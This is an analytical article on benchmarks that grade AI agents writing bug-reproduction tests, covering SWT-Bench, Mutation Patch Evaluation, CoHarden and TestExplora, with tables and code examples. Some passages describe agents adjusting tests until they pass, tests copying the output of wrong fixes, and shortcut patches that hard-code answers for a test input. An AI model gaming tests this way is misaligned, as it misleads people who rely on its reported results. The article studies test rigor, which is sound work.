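Coverage still helps distinguish tests that the success rate groups together. A failed test that reached the repaired lines came closer to succeeding than one that did not, and a successful test may exercise only one of several places that the fix changed. On the Lite set, the developers' own tests average 72% coverage. In Kusama and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5's tests covered 59% of the changed lines on tasks where it succeeded. They still covered 37% on tasks where it failed, so reaching the repaired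 code was not enough to succeed.

Neither measure depends on where the agent got its expected value, and neither shows whether a test would accept a wrong fix or reject a different correct one.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. All methods in this table used GPT-4 on the Lite set.

| Method | Success rate | At least one fail-to-pass test | Change coverage |
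|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, standard patch format | 3.6% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| One prompt, simplified patch format | 9.4% | 10.1% | 21.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Aider | 12.7% | 17.0% | 27.8% |
| LIBRO | 14.1% | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| SWE-agent | 15.9% | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| SWE-agent+ | 18.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

Many of the early failures were formatting errors. In the standard format, the harness could apply fewer than half of GPT-4's answers as patches. Mündler and colleagues also tested AutoCodeRover, Aider and SWE-agent, which were built to repair code, and adapted them mostly by rewording their instructions. SWE-agent+ differs from SWE-agent only in being explicitly told to run the tests before submitting. Aider had the highest change coverage and produced more fail-to-pass tests than SWE-agent, but it ranked lower because of tests that failed after the fix.

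LIBRO, published for Java by Kang and colleagues in 2023, was the strongest earlier method designed for this task. It has a model write several tests, runs them on the buggy version, and selects one whose error resembles the problem in the issue. In the adapted version, GPT-4 wrote five tests and judged whether each error matched the issue, and LIBRO submitted the shortest test in the preferred group. This selection compares the bug's symptom with the report but doesn't separately check the expected value, so a test with the right input and a wrong constant can look as convincing as a correct one. Always picking the best of the five tests would have given 20.3%, and LIBRO closed a little under half of the gap between a single attempt and that figure.

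TDD-Bench Verified, a second benchmark from 2024, draws on the same source as SWT-Bench and also gives the test writer only the issue and the old code. According to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, its criteria for including tasks are stricter, and it runs only the tests that an agent contributed, whereas SWT-Bench may run whole test files. Models perform similarly on both.

Scores have since risen considerably. On the Verified set, *DPIAgent* (August 2026) reported 86.17% using GPT-5. Without its final selection step, the system reached 81.76%. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, reached 79.80% with the same model. In September 2026, Kusama and colleagues measured 82.5% for Claude Opus 5 on their Python tasks, which corresponds to 33 of 40.

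A March 2026 copy of the SWT-Bench leaderboard lists two first places for the Lite set, 89.1% for Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen and 52.5% for IBM's e-Otter++. The leaderboard probably ranks systems that write stand-alone scripts separately from those that add tests to the project's own test suite. In *ReProAgent*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) reported 58.43% on Lite and 70.30% on Verified.

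DPIAgent's selection step partly makes up for not having the fixed version of the code. The system writes six candidate tests, one from the original issue and five from reworded copies, and has SWE-agent write three trial repairs. It then prefers the test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the most trial repairs. The expected value in a test that passes on a trial repair matches that repair's output, but the repair is only the system's own attempt to fix the issue. If the repair is wrong, the test will probably be wrong too, so trial repairs are a much weaker source of expected values than the reference fix.

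### When the issue contains the answer

One SWT-Bench task, django-15347, concerns the messages that Django, a web framework, shows to a site's visitors. Each message has a field called `extra_tags`. The user who filed the issue reports that when this field holds an empty string and Django saves and reloads the message, the field comes back as `None` (Python's marker for a missing value) "instead of the empty string", and that this caused an error on a real page. The issue includes code that saves and reloads such a message, and it names the class at fault and the mistaken check inside it.

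Zhang and colleagues print the test that their agent wrote. Without the imports and some redundant lines, it amounts to this:

```python
def test_empty_tags_survive():
    message = Message(10, "hello", extra_tags="")
    saved = MessageEncoder().encode(message)
    restored = MessageDecoder().decode(saved)
    assert restored.extra_tags == ""
```

The issue contains everything the agent needs to write a test that earns credit: the input (a message with empty tags), the wrong output (`None`) and the right one (the empty string). The agent can confirm the wrong output by running the code, and it can take the right one from the user's report.

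The full test also asserts that the restored tags equal the original ones. This should hold for any tags, so the agent came close to writing a property test, but it checked only one input.

An even plainer case comes from Multi-SWT-Bench. A user of Day.js, a JavaScript date library, reported that it misstated how long ago a certain moment was, and gave the expected text, "4 months ago". The buggy version returned "Infinity years ago". The successful test asserts exactly the text the user gave.

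*Echo* (2026) discusses another Django task from SWT-Bench, django-12284, whose report does not clearly state the expected behavior or the minimal conditions that trigger the failure, so an agent has to work out the expected behavior from the project itself. Other bugs need no expected value. If a call crashes on the buggy version and works on the fixed one, a test can succeed just by making that call, much like the NoException baseline on Defects4J.

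The meaning of a success rate depends heavily on how the tasks divide among these types, but neither Mündler and colleagues nor Kusama and colleagues count the issues that state the correct output. Both groups examined issue length instead. Mündler and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments that longer issues were generally easier, up to a point, while Kusama and colleagues found no consistent relationship. Length is a poor substitute because a long error trace may contain only the wrong behavior, while a phrase as short as "expected [1, 3, 3]" states the correct output. It would be more useful to label each issue by whether it states the output, implies it or leaves it open, and then compare success rates across the three groups.

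### What a transcribed value is worth as evidence

SWT-Bench asks agents to turn users' statements into tests, so a pass that relies on an expected value copied from the issue is not trivial. Developers also copy such values when they write tests for reported bugs. An agent that ignored an explicit "expected" line and tried to work out the output on its own would be doing the job badly.

Stating the expected output in the issue does not make the task easy. LIBRO and a later method, Issue2Test, both failed on django-15347 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In the Day.js case, the test also had to load two plugins and set the clock to a fixed date, because "4 months ago" is correct only for a limited time. Other runs of the same agent on the same issue submitted an empty test file or no test.

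*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani et al., 2026) examines 435 failed tests from two tools, each run with two small models. The most common causes were errors in setting up the test environment (120) and incorrect use of a library (101). Only 58 tests had an incorrect assertion, and another 26 expected the right content in the wrong format. These two categories make up 19% of all the failures and 22% of those from the newer model, GPT-5-mini.

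That figure could mean either that the models are good at inferring correct behavior or that the issues often state it. The study doesn't separate the two, though a small follow-up experiment points towards the second. Filippelli and colleagues added a sentence of guidance to 11 issues on which a tool had failed. For three tests with incorrect assertions, the sentence specified what the assertion should reflect, and all three new tests succeeded. One of the original three had accepted only an empty list, and the guidance was to allow for every file format that the function should return. For library mistakes, similar guidance helped in two of six cases. The three successes suggest that the model had not inferred the correct behavior without help, but three cases are very few, and a second attempt without the hint might have succeeded too.

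Mündler and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the fix itself. On 172 tasks, GPT-4 wrote a test from a single prompt, with or without a proposed patch and the files it changed. The reference fix and an incorrect patch each raised the success rate from 8.1% to 10.5%. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, seeing the fixed code nearly tripled the number of effective tests, possibly because their prompts contained no bug report and the fixed code was the main evidence of what the method should do. In SWT-Bench, the issue already provides some of that evidence. Other factors may also have limited the benefit, since GPT-4 could not run the patched code, the prompt warned that the patch might be wrong, and the model struggled with more basic matters. For example, giving it the right test file to edit raised success to 15.1%.

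In 2024 SWE-agent succeeded on 44 test-writing tasks and 50 repair tasks in the Lite set, but only seven involved the same bug, about what chance would produce (44 × 50 ÷ 276 ≈ 8). One might expect more overlap if writing a successful test meant that the agent had understood the bug. Mündler and colleagues conclude that writing a test and writing a fix are distinct tasks. That is reasonable, since knowing the right output is different from knowing which line to change, but it also means that a high score on one task is weak evidence of ability at the other.

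The constant may also come from the model's training data. Mündler and colleagues warn that most of the issues predate the training cutoff of the models they tested. The generated tests included at least one fail-to-pass test for 8.4% of issues from before GPT-4's cutoff and 4.8% of issues from after it, but there were so few recent issues that the difference could easily be chance. The repaired code is more likely to be in the training data of newer models.

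The success rate is weakest as evidence that an agent can find unknown bugs. A bug report tells the agent that a bug exists, roughly what goes wrong, and often which input to try. An agent searching for unreported bugs would have to find all this out itself and recognise a wrong output without a user's complaint. TestExplora, a later benchmark, withholds the report for this reason.

None of this makes the test less useful to a project that already has the report. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both repairs and tests for the same issues, and kept a repair only if every generated test passed on the repaired code. Of the remaining repairs, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without the filter, but the filter kept only 20% of all correct repairs. Zhang and colleagues later used ReProAgent's tests to help SWE-agent repair issues in the Lite set, and the number of resolved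 issues rose from 143 to 153.

In the 2024 experiment, slightly more than half of the repairs kept after filtering with the generated tests were still wrong. Later evaluations also run tests on wrong fixes to check whether the tests accept them.

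## SymPy issue 21612: three tests and two fixes

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* opens with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic math. When SymPy printed a fraction whose denominator was also a fraction, it left out the brackets around the denominator, so x/(1/y) came out as `x/1/y`. Python divides from left to right, so for x = 6 and y = 2 the printed expression evaluates to 3 instead of 12.

21612 is the number of the pull request that fixed the bug. SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.9* (2021) list it as a fix for denominators that are powers. SymPy treats 1/y as a power (y to the power −1). The printer already put brackets around denominators that were products, and the reference fix extended this type check to powers.

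In issue 21537, the user reports giving SymPy a nested fraction written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and getting `((a**3 + b)/c)/1/(c**2)`, where `**` means "to the power of". The user expected `((a**3 + b)/c)/(1/(c**2))`, which is the correct output. An agent could copy this expected value from the issue, as with "4 months ago" in the Day.js example.

### An exact constant as the strongest test

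*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares three generated tests for this bug. In outline, they make these assertions about the printed text:

```python
# Exact output (the test also checks a second expression)
assert printed == "((a**3 + b)/c)/(1/(c**2))"

# Anything but the known wrong output
assert printed != "((a**3 + b)/c)/1/(c**2)"

# A simplified form
assert printed == "c*(a**3 + b)"
```

The comparison also includes a plausible wrong fix that simplifies the expression before printing it. The nested fraction becomes `c*(a**3 + b)`, which has the same value and no denominator that needs brackets. But the faulty type check remains, so the printer can still omit brackets from expressions that the simplification doesn't cover.

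| Assertion | Buggy version | Reference fix | Wrong fix | Fail-to-pass credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output on two inputs | fails | passes | fails | yes |
| Anything but the known wrong output | fails | passes | passes | yes |
| Simplified form | fails | fails | passes | no |

A benchmark that banned hard-coded expected values would reject the best of these tests and keep the loose one, which would pass even if the printer returned an empty string. An exact expected value can still be wrong, though. The simplified form is also an exact constant and is mathematically correct, but the printer is supposed to show the expression as it was built.

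Among tests that check only the output for one input x and accept the fixed version's output F(x), the strictest requires the output to equal F(x), because it rejects every program that returns anything else on x. An agent can write this test by copying F(x), without understanding the bug. Running tests on wrong fixes therefore measures how strict the tests are, but can't determine where their expected values came from.

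A property-based test would not necessarily do better here. A natural property to check is that the printed text, read back as a formula, has the same value as the original. On the nested fraction, this check rejects the buggy version but accepts the wrong fix, because `c*(a**3 + b)` has the right value. The test would catch the wrong fix only if its input generator produced another expression for which the brackets are still missing.

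### Grading a test by the wrong fixes it rejects

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* turns the comparison into a procedure called Mutation Patch Evaluation. For each SWT-Bench task, it uses the reference fix and the developers' own test for the bug. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rewrites the reference fix into 280 variants that are meant to look plausible but be wrong, 56 of each of these kinds:

- *Vanilla* fixes are free attempts, with no instruction about how to go wrong.
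- *Symptom suppression* hides the signal that a test looks for, for example by catching an exception and discarding it while the result stays wrong.
- An *incomplete fix* repairs only part of the problem, such as one stage of a pipeline that is faulty in several.
- An *input-specific shortcut* returns a prepared answer for the test's input, like the special case for [3, 1, 3] in the quicksort example.
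- *Behavior substitution* replaces the central expression of the reference fix with a similar one, such as `>=` for `>`. The SymPy fix that simplifies the expression belongs here.

The procedure replaces variants that don't apply or run, and then runs each remaining variant against the generated test and the developers' test. There are four possible results:

| | Passes the developers' test | Fails the developers' test |
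|---|---|---|
| **Passes the generated test** | both accept | only the generated test accepts |
| **Fails the generated test** | only the developers' test accepts | both reject |

The laxity rate measures how often the generated test is the more permissive of the two:

laxity rate = variants that only the generated test accepts ÷ all variants.

A test that earns fail-to-pass credit is *rigorous* if its laxity rate is below 0.202 and *lax* otherwise. In a full pool of 280 variants, the boundary falls between 56 and 57. A test that rejects the reference fix is *misaligned*, regardless of its results on the variants. In the experiments, every test that earned no fail-to-pass credit was misaligned, except those for which the harness produced no result.

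The classification does not use the lower left cell of the table, where the generated test rejects a variant that the developers' test accepts. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes such variants as behaviorally valid repairs, so a test that rejects many of them is too strict, but it can still count as rigorous. Copying a constant from the fixed version may make a test too strict in this way if the constant includes a detail that the specification leaves open, such as the order of two people born in the same year.

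### The effect on repairs

A test can help an agent repair a bug by giving it a specific check to pass. To measure this, *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* took tests that four existing systems had written for SWT-Bench and gave each one, along with the issue, to a repair agent (OpenHands with GPT-5-mini). It compared each result with a run of the same agent on the same task without a test. A task counts as resolved if the repair passes the developers' test.

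| Class of test | Tests | Resolved without the test | Resolved with the test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

Rigorous tests produced about 47 additional successful repairs. The average gain across all tests with fail-to-pass credit is 4.3 points, even though half of those tests contributed nothing.

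The two classes are the same size because the cutoff of 0.202 is the median laxity rate, so the equal split doesn't show how common weak tests are. The difference in repairs doesn't depend much on the cutoff. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* tried values from 0.05 to 0.50, and rigorous tests always helped more, by 5.6 to 8.5 points. The gain of exactly zero for lax tests is less stable. It rises to 2.5 points at a cutoff of 0.05, where the lax class contains 789 tests.

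Rigorous tests also helped more than lax ones for each of the four systems. The advantage was largest for LogicStar (13.8 points against 0.2) and smallest for OpenHands (4.9 against 2.2). With around 130 tests in each class, the OpenHands difference is too small to mean much. The agent ran only once with each test, and all the tests for a task were compared with the same single run without a test. If that run failed by chance, up to four tests could appear more helpful than they were.

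A more serious problem is that the developers' test helps decide which generated tests are rigorous and also decides whether a repair is correct. A generated test that closely matches the developers' test therefore gives the repair agent a preview of how its work will be scored. In the SymPy case, an agent given the exact expected string would learn both that brackets are needed and how the text should look. Some of the 8.5 points may come from this preview rather than from a better understanding of the bug. A separate judgment of the repairs, for example by people who had seen neither test, would help determine how much.

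### How wrong are the wrong fixes?

A laxity rate of 20% does not mean that a test would accept one in five of the wrong repairs that agents produce, because the variants used to measure it are written to separate two tests. The model that writes them sees the reference fix and both tests, in random order and without being told which is which, and its prompt asks for a patch that passes one test and fails the other. Elsewhere, *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes the aim as finding fixes that pass both tests but leave the bug in place. Such fixes would fall in the "both accept" cell and lower the laxity rate, so the rate depends on which aim the model follows.

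The model is given the test being graded, so it can write variants that target that test's gaps. This makes the check demanding, but the rates of two tests are harder to compare because each test faces variants tailored to it. The variants also start from the correct repair, whereas an agent's wrong repair usually starts from the buggy code and a misreading of the issue. GPT-5-mini wrote all the variants, so the pool will contain few mistakes of the types that this model rarely generates.

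Mutation Patch Evaluation relies on the developers' test to decide whether a variant is wrong, with no independent check. If that test demands an unnecessary detail, a generated test that accepts a correct alternative looks too lenient. If the developers' test is too weak, a wrong variant can pass both tests and count as agreement between them.

There is evidence that developers' tests are often too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, a manually checked set of 500 repair tasks, where wrong patches can expose gaps in the tests that score an agent's repair. A model wrote additional tests for code related to each reference fix. It then wrote faulty patches that passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the reference fix. If a faulty patch also passed the new tests, a model wrote another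 test to reject it.

One of their examples comes from Django's PostgreSQL connection code. The reference fix converts the password to a string before passing it to another program, because Python's `subprocess.run` accepts only strings there. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already a string. Twenty-five patches that leave out the conversion pass this test but fail one with a non-string password. The original test's expected value was correct, but its input didn't expose the missing conversion.

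Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. They then re-scored 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. If most of these rejections are justified, some repairs counted as successes in the experiment with rigorous and lax tests were probably wrong too, because that experiment used the same kind of developers' tests.

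Tests written to catch more wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Yu and colleagues therefore had a model look for tests tied too closely to the reference fix, including those with hard-coded error messages, and rewrite them more generally. They also loosened tests that rejected patches judged equivalent to the reference fix. The classes in Mutation Patch Evaluation include no such correction.

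The SymPy string and an error message are both exact constants, but the specification usually determines more of the SymPy string. The brackets are mathematically necessary, and the library's existing output shows how it normally writes a fraction. The wording of an error message is often up to the programmer.

Manual checking reduces such problems but does not eliminate them. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI about its use of the benchmark, reports that 93 developers checked the tasks, with three reviewing each one. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks still contain errors.

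### When one agent writes the test and the fix

Outside a benchmark, an agent often writes the repair and the test together. If it records the output of a wrong repair as the expected value, the test will still fail on the old code and pass on the new.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* had OpenHands with GPT-5-mini write both for 433 tasks, with these results:

| | Test earns fail-to-pass credit | Test earns no credit |
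|---|---|---|
| **Fix correct** | 233 | 34 |
| **Fix wrong** | 80 | 86 |

The fix was wrong in 166 tasks and the test in 120. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 46 tasks, or 10.6%. Both were wrong in 86, or 19.9%, which is 1.87 times as many. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* takes this as a sign that the test and the fix share a misreading of the intended behavior. That is plausible, but difficult tasks would produce some of the same pattern, since a vague issue makes both a wrong test and a wrong fix more likely even when separate agents write them. Measuring how often both are wrong when separate agents write them for the same tasks would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper compares its result only with the rate expected under independence.

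The 80 tasks with a creditable test and a wrong fix are more direct evidence of lax tests. In each, the agent stopped after its test passed on its own wrong fix, and the test also passes on the reference fix. So about a quarter of the 313 creditable tests passed on a wrong fix that nobody had designed to get past them.

CoHarden, the system that *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes, tries to reduce both problems. The agent first writes a test while it cannot change the program, so it has no fix whose output it could copy. It then writes a fix and a revised test, and checks that the test fails without the fix and passes with it. Next, a model creates up to 12 faulty variants of the fix, and CoHarden runs the new and previous tests on them. If more than 20% of all the variants fail the previous test but pass the new one, CoHarden restores the original test and continues. If the test has changed and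 stays within that limit, the process ends. Otherwise the agent gets feedback on the variants its test failed to reject and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The following results are for the same model and the same 433 tasks.

| Method | Issues resolved | Fail-to-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without the hardening rounds | 61.0% | 82.6% |
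| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Five rounds of general self-review | 63.8% | 66.7% |

Without the hardening rounds, the agent has a higher fail-to-pass rate, but its issue resolution rate is 8.4 points lower. Choosing between the two versions by fail-to-pass rate alone would therefore favor the one that is worse at repairing bugs. Stricter tests can be wrong in more ways, and some of the hardened tests evidently failed on the reference fix. The general self-review had the same number of rounds, so extra attempts alone don't explain CoHarden's advantage.

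CoHarden also improved repairs with stronger models. It resolved 76.2% of the issues with GPT-5.4 and 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 70.0% and 70.8% when the same agent wrote the test and the fix without CoHarden. With GPT-5.4, however, its fail-to-pass rate was only 1.4 points higher.

The rigor of the final tests is less certain. CoHarden compares each test with the one before it, so if both accept the same wrong variants, its laxity measure is zero and the process can stop. Only 106 of the 433 tasks still needed new variants in the second round. The published results include the number of resolved issues and the fail-to-pass rate, but not laxity rates for the finished tests, which would have shown directly whether the rounds made the tests stricter.

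CoHarden's first prompt also covers where the expected value comes from. The agent should reuse the inputs and wrong outputs that the user observed, but treat the user's account of what should have happened as a claim to verify. It may assert a specific value if it can derive it from a stable source such as mathematics, the documentation or existing tests. Otherwise, the recommended approach is to assert a property that any correct fix must preserve, for example that converting a value and converting it back returns the original. Under this rule, the agent could assert the SymPy string, even though it also appears in the issue. Removing the test-first phase lowers the issue resolution rate by 7.0 points, but that phase combines these instructions with the ban on changing the program, so the experiment doesn't show how much either contributes.

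## TestExplora: documentation in place of a bug report

An agent that has neither the fixed version nor a bug report needs another source for the correct output. *TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses the program's documentation. The benchmark contains 2,389 tasks from 1,552 pull requests in 482 Python projects. Each task gives the agent the interface and documentation of code with a real bug that the developers later fixed. The agent sees no issue, error message or description of the fix, and has to write tests that fail where the code departs from its documentation.

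Liu, Luo and colleagues call this goal proactive discovery and distinguish it from checking that later changes don't break working code and from reproducing reported bugs. Evaluations that assume the existing code is correct, such as coverage scores, fall into what they call a "compliance trap".

The prompt still narrows the agent's search by listing the functions or classes to test and requesting tests that could expose an incorrect implementation. EvoSuite had a similar advantage in the Defects4J experiments.

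### Choosing the pull requests

Liu, Luo and colleagues kept a pull request only if a chain of function calls leads from the developers' tests to a function that the fix changes. This ensures that a test can reach the bug through the functions named in the prompt. The filter concerns the test's input and doesn't affect where the expected value comes from.

Another filter removes pull requests that change docstrings, the descriptions that Python developers write inside the code. This prevents agents from copying expected outputs that developers added to a docstring along with the fix. For example, a developer who fixes a day-of-the-year function that mishandles leap years might add to its docstring that 29 February gives 60, and an agent that saw the new docstring could copy the 60 into a test. The filter also removes cases in which the developers changed their minds about the intended behavior,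 where the old docstring would contradict the fixed code.

Liu, Luo and colleagues ran the developers' tests before and after each fix to confirm that tests can detect the change in behavior. Without this check, some tasks might have no possible fail-to-pass test, but the check doesn't prevent copying.

### Black box and white box

In the black-box setting, the model sees only the signatures and documentation of the functions to be tested. In the lay summary of *TestExplora* on the ICML website, the model gets only documentation, which fits this setting. In the white-box setting, the model also sees the code of these functions and their dependencies, all from the buggy version. Agents that explore the project and run commands work only in the white-box setting.

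A constant copied from the buggy version's output earns no credit, because the assertion passes on that version, but the buggy code can still influence the expected values. Liu, Luo and colleagues print DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a task from cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The documentation included an example in which a user picks "App" from a list of names and "App" becomes the first element, but it didn't give the rest of the list. The model worked out the rest from the code, which removes the chosen name and reinserts it at the front, and then asserted the complete list, `["App", "HelloWorld"]`. This constant combined a documented rule with a detail of the buggy implementation. DeepSeek-R1's tests for this task earned credit, but not because of any assertion that the buggy code satisfies.

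Whether the code helps depends on the model. On a subset called TestExplora-Lite, GPT-5-mini's fail-to-pass rate rose from 7.67% in the black-box setting to 11.84% in the white-box setting, while GPT-4o's fell from 3.6% to 2.2%. Liu, Luo and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o could not pick out the relevant parts of so much code. It may also have based its expected results on the faulty code, as the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments did.

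### The headline maximum and the main results

The abstract of *TestExplora* gives 16.06% as the maximum fail-to-pass rate, but the highest score in the main results table is GPT-5-mini's 11.84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the 16.06% in a separate white-box comparison, where Liu, Luo and colleagues tested some stronger models. That score represents 53 of the 330 pull requests in TestExplora-Lite, which they selected for the quality of its human-written docstrings, rather than a result on all 2,389 tasks. The paper also reports a higher score of 17.27% for GPT-5-mini working through SWE-agent.

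The following white-box results are all from that comparison.

| Model and method | Tests that pass on the fixed version | Fail-to-pass rate | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 63.72% | 3.03% | 10.22 |
| GPT-5-mini, one prompt | 77.68% | 12.79% | 7.69 |
| GPT-5, one prompt | 84.88% | 15.15% | 9.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one prompt | 87.52% | 16.06% | 23.94 |
| GPT-5-mini with Trae Agent | 88.50% | 14.55% | 12.79 |
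| GPT-5-mini with SWE-agent | 93.81% | 17.27% | 23.09 |

GPT-5-mini's score with one prompt is about three pull requests higher here than in the main table. Differences of that size, including the one between SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are too small to support a ranking.

Scores are lower on the full set than on Lite. In the black-box setting, none of the six models in the main experiment scored above 5.5% on the full set in any period of the data. In the white-box setting, o4-mini scored 5.92% on the full set and 6.5% on Lite.

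With five attempts per pull request, SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini succeeded at least once on 98 of the 330 (29.7%), so the model can write more of these tests than it does in a single attempt. A developer looking for an unknown bug would benefit less, because without the fixed version nobody can tell which of the five attempts is right.

All six models did best when the code to be tested consisted only of functions (3.2% to 7.8%) and worst when it mixed functions and classes (0.3% to 2.0%). They also did best on scientific and engineering software, where GPT-5-mini succeeded on 11.3% of tasks, compared with 4.3% for software development tools. A description of a mathematical function often determines its output completely, which would make documentation a better oracle there. But such functions are also easier to call correctly, so these breakdowns don't show how much of the difference is due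 to the documentation.

### Why correct tests so often miss the bug

Most of the tests written by each method in the table pass on the fixed version, yet every method earned credit on less than a fifth of the pull requests. One explanation is that the tests check for correct behavior on inputs that don't expose the bug, like the earlier quicksort test on [5, 2, 9].

A high pass rate on the fixed version doesn't require understanding the documentation either. The two versions agree on most inputs, so an agent that records the buggy program's output will usually write tests that also pass after the fix. SWE-agent can do this because it can run the code, and with GPT-5-mini it regularly ran tests and Python scripts. Its pass rate was 93.81%, compared with 77.68% for the same model without an agent. The higher rate may partly come from adjusting tests until they passed on the buggy version. *TestMap*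 (2026), a paper on recording evidence about generated tests, warns that keeping only passing tests favors those that confirm the current implementation.

The scoring rule could account for another part of the gap. The formula for the fail-to-pass rate requires only one fail-to-pass test, but Liu, Luo and colleagues write in their discussion that a set of tests succeeds only if every test in it is correct. Their results fit the stricter rule, since success rates tend to fall as the number of tests grows and no set of more than 96 tests succeeded. Under this rule, a set containing a test that finds the bug gets no credit if another test has a wrong expected value.

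If a share p of the tests pass on the fixed version and errors occur independently, a set of n tests is entirely correct with probability p^n. For GPT-5-mini with one prompt, this is 0.7768^7.69, or about 14%, which is close to its fail-to-pass rate of 12.79%. Wrong tests alone could therefore explain nearly the whole gap for that model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 4%, far below its actual rate of 16.06%. If the strict rule applied, its errors must have been concentrated in some of the sets, leaving more of the others entirely correct. Missed bugs would then explain more of the gap. Separating the two causes would require counting the sets that pass completely on both versions.

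Wrong expected values are common. Assertions that don't match the program's output and badly configured mocks (stand-ins for other parts of a program) were the most frequent errors for all models in both settings. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote dozens of tests for flashtext, a library that finds keywords in text. One was meant to catch programs that wrongly find a keyword inside a longer word, but it asserted that searching "Pythonic is good" for "Python" should return a match.

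In TestEvo-Bench, where agents could run the new code, at most 0.4% of the tests ran and failed on it. In TestExplora, even the best method had 6% of its tests fail on the fixed version, as one would expect if the agents had no access to that version's output.

### Newer models on related tasks

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence on current models comes from two benchmarks in which models also work without a bug report, but repair the code instead of writing a test.

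*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a whole project and asks it to find and fix as many bugs as it can. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7% of 4,068 known bugs. On a subset of 20 projects, it resolved 4.8% without help, 11.0% when told which files the real fixes had changed, and 75.3% when given users' issue reports. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets an easier task, in which the agent looks for one target bug in a named area of a web application. Five agents fixed between 35.0% and 51.5% of these bugs, and about 96% when the prompt described the bug and the expected behavior.

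TestExplora also names the code to be tested, so current models would probably score well above 16% on it. Still, results on both newer benchmarks suggest that a bug report removes most of the difficulty.

Part of the remaining difficulty is recognizing wrong behavior. In one SWEeper-Bench bug, a board shared in Focalboard, a project management tool, does not appear in the recipient's sidebar. Claude Opus 5 saw the empty sidebar but judged it intended, because the project's existing tests wrongly expected no update there.

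For other bugs, the project may contain no adequate oracle. Lieret and colleagues had three models judge, three times each, whether a reader could infer the correct behavior from the repository alone. They kept a bug only if every judgment was yes, which removed 40% of the candidates. Requiring unanimity probably excluded some bugs that a careful reader could have recognized, but the share removed could have been higher if the models had considered only documentation and not types, existing tests and referenced standards. If a similar share of TestExplora's bugs contradict nothing in the developers' own documentation, even a perfect agent could not derive the expected values for those tasks from that documentation.

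### Documentation written from the fixed code

Developers often write short docstrings or none, so Liu, Luo and colleagues used DocAgent, a system of language models that writes documentation from code. One part collects related code from the project, another reads the target function, a third writes the description and a fourth checks it. For a function in isort, which sorts import statements, the documentation is several paragraphs long and explains how each configuration setting changes the output.

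According to Liu, Luo and colleagues, DocAgent read only the fixed version of the code, which they call the "head repository". They see no risk of leakage because DocAgent did not see the patch or any error messages, but its documentation can reveal what changed without them. In the leap-year example, the fixed code contains a branch for 29 February, so a thorough description would probably mention the date and what the function returns for it. A test writer would then have both the input that triggers the bug and the expected value. In the white-box setting, the test writer could also see that the buggy code lacks this branch.

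Human-written docstrings are the same before and after the fix, but DocAgent wrote its descriptions after the fix, which undoes part of the protection from the docstring filter. The buggy version was also available, since the code that Liu, Luo and colleagues released for building the benchmark extracts each project's functions both before and after the pull request.

TestExplora checked for leakage with human reviewers, who found none in 200 randomly chosen cases, and with GPT-5, which flagged 16 of the 1,552 pull requests (1.03%) for documentation that leaked the patch. If all 16 had led to undeserved successes, they would have added about one percentage point to a score. That would matter on the full set, where scores are in single digits, but it would not change the overall conclusions. Leakage is harder to catch when a description presents the fixed behavior as normal and never mentions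 a change, because reviewers would have good reason to accept it as an accurate account of the intended behavior.

Liu, Luo and colleagues compared generated documentation with human-written documentation on TestExplora-Lite in the black-box setting. All six models had higher fail-to-pass rates with the generated documentation, by 0.61 to 6.06 points. GPT-5-mini gained the most. Its increase amounts to 20 additional pull requests, which is a lot for a model that scored 7.67% in the main black-box results. The share of its tests that pass on the fixed version also rose, by 10.12 points.

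Either leakage from the fixed code or more detailed documentation would produce these gains. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, even a description generated from the buggy code nearly doubled the number of effective tests, so detail alone can help considerably. Running DocAgent on the buggy versions and repeating the comparison would show how much of the gain depends on the fixed code.

If the reference fix is right and the description covers only intended behavior, documentation generated from the fixed code matches the specification, and a constant derived from it is correct. But the documentation may also include accidental details that look like requirements, such as the order of two people born in the same year. If the fix is wrong, the documentation will describe the wrong behavior as intended, and a test that agrees with it will earn credit. Either way, the task differs from real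 bug discovery, where no fix exists yet and documentation generated from the current code might describe the bug as intended behavior.

### Constants remain allowed

TestExplora restricts what an agent can see but not how it writes its assertions. The prompt calls for tests with "valid inputs and expected outputs". The benchmark scores a hard-coded expected value the same way as a check of a general property, whether or not the value follows from the documentation.

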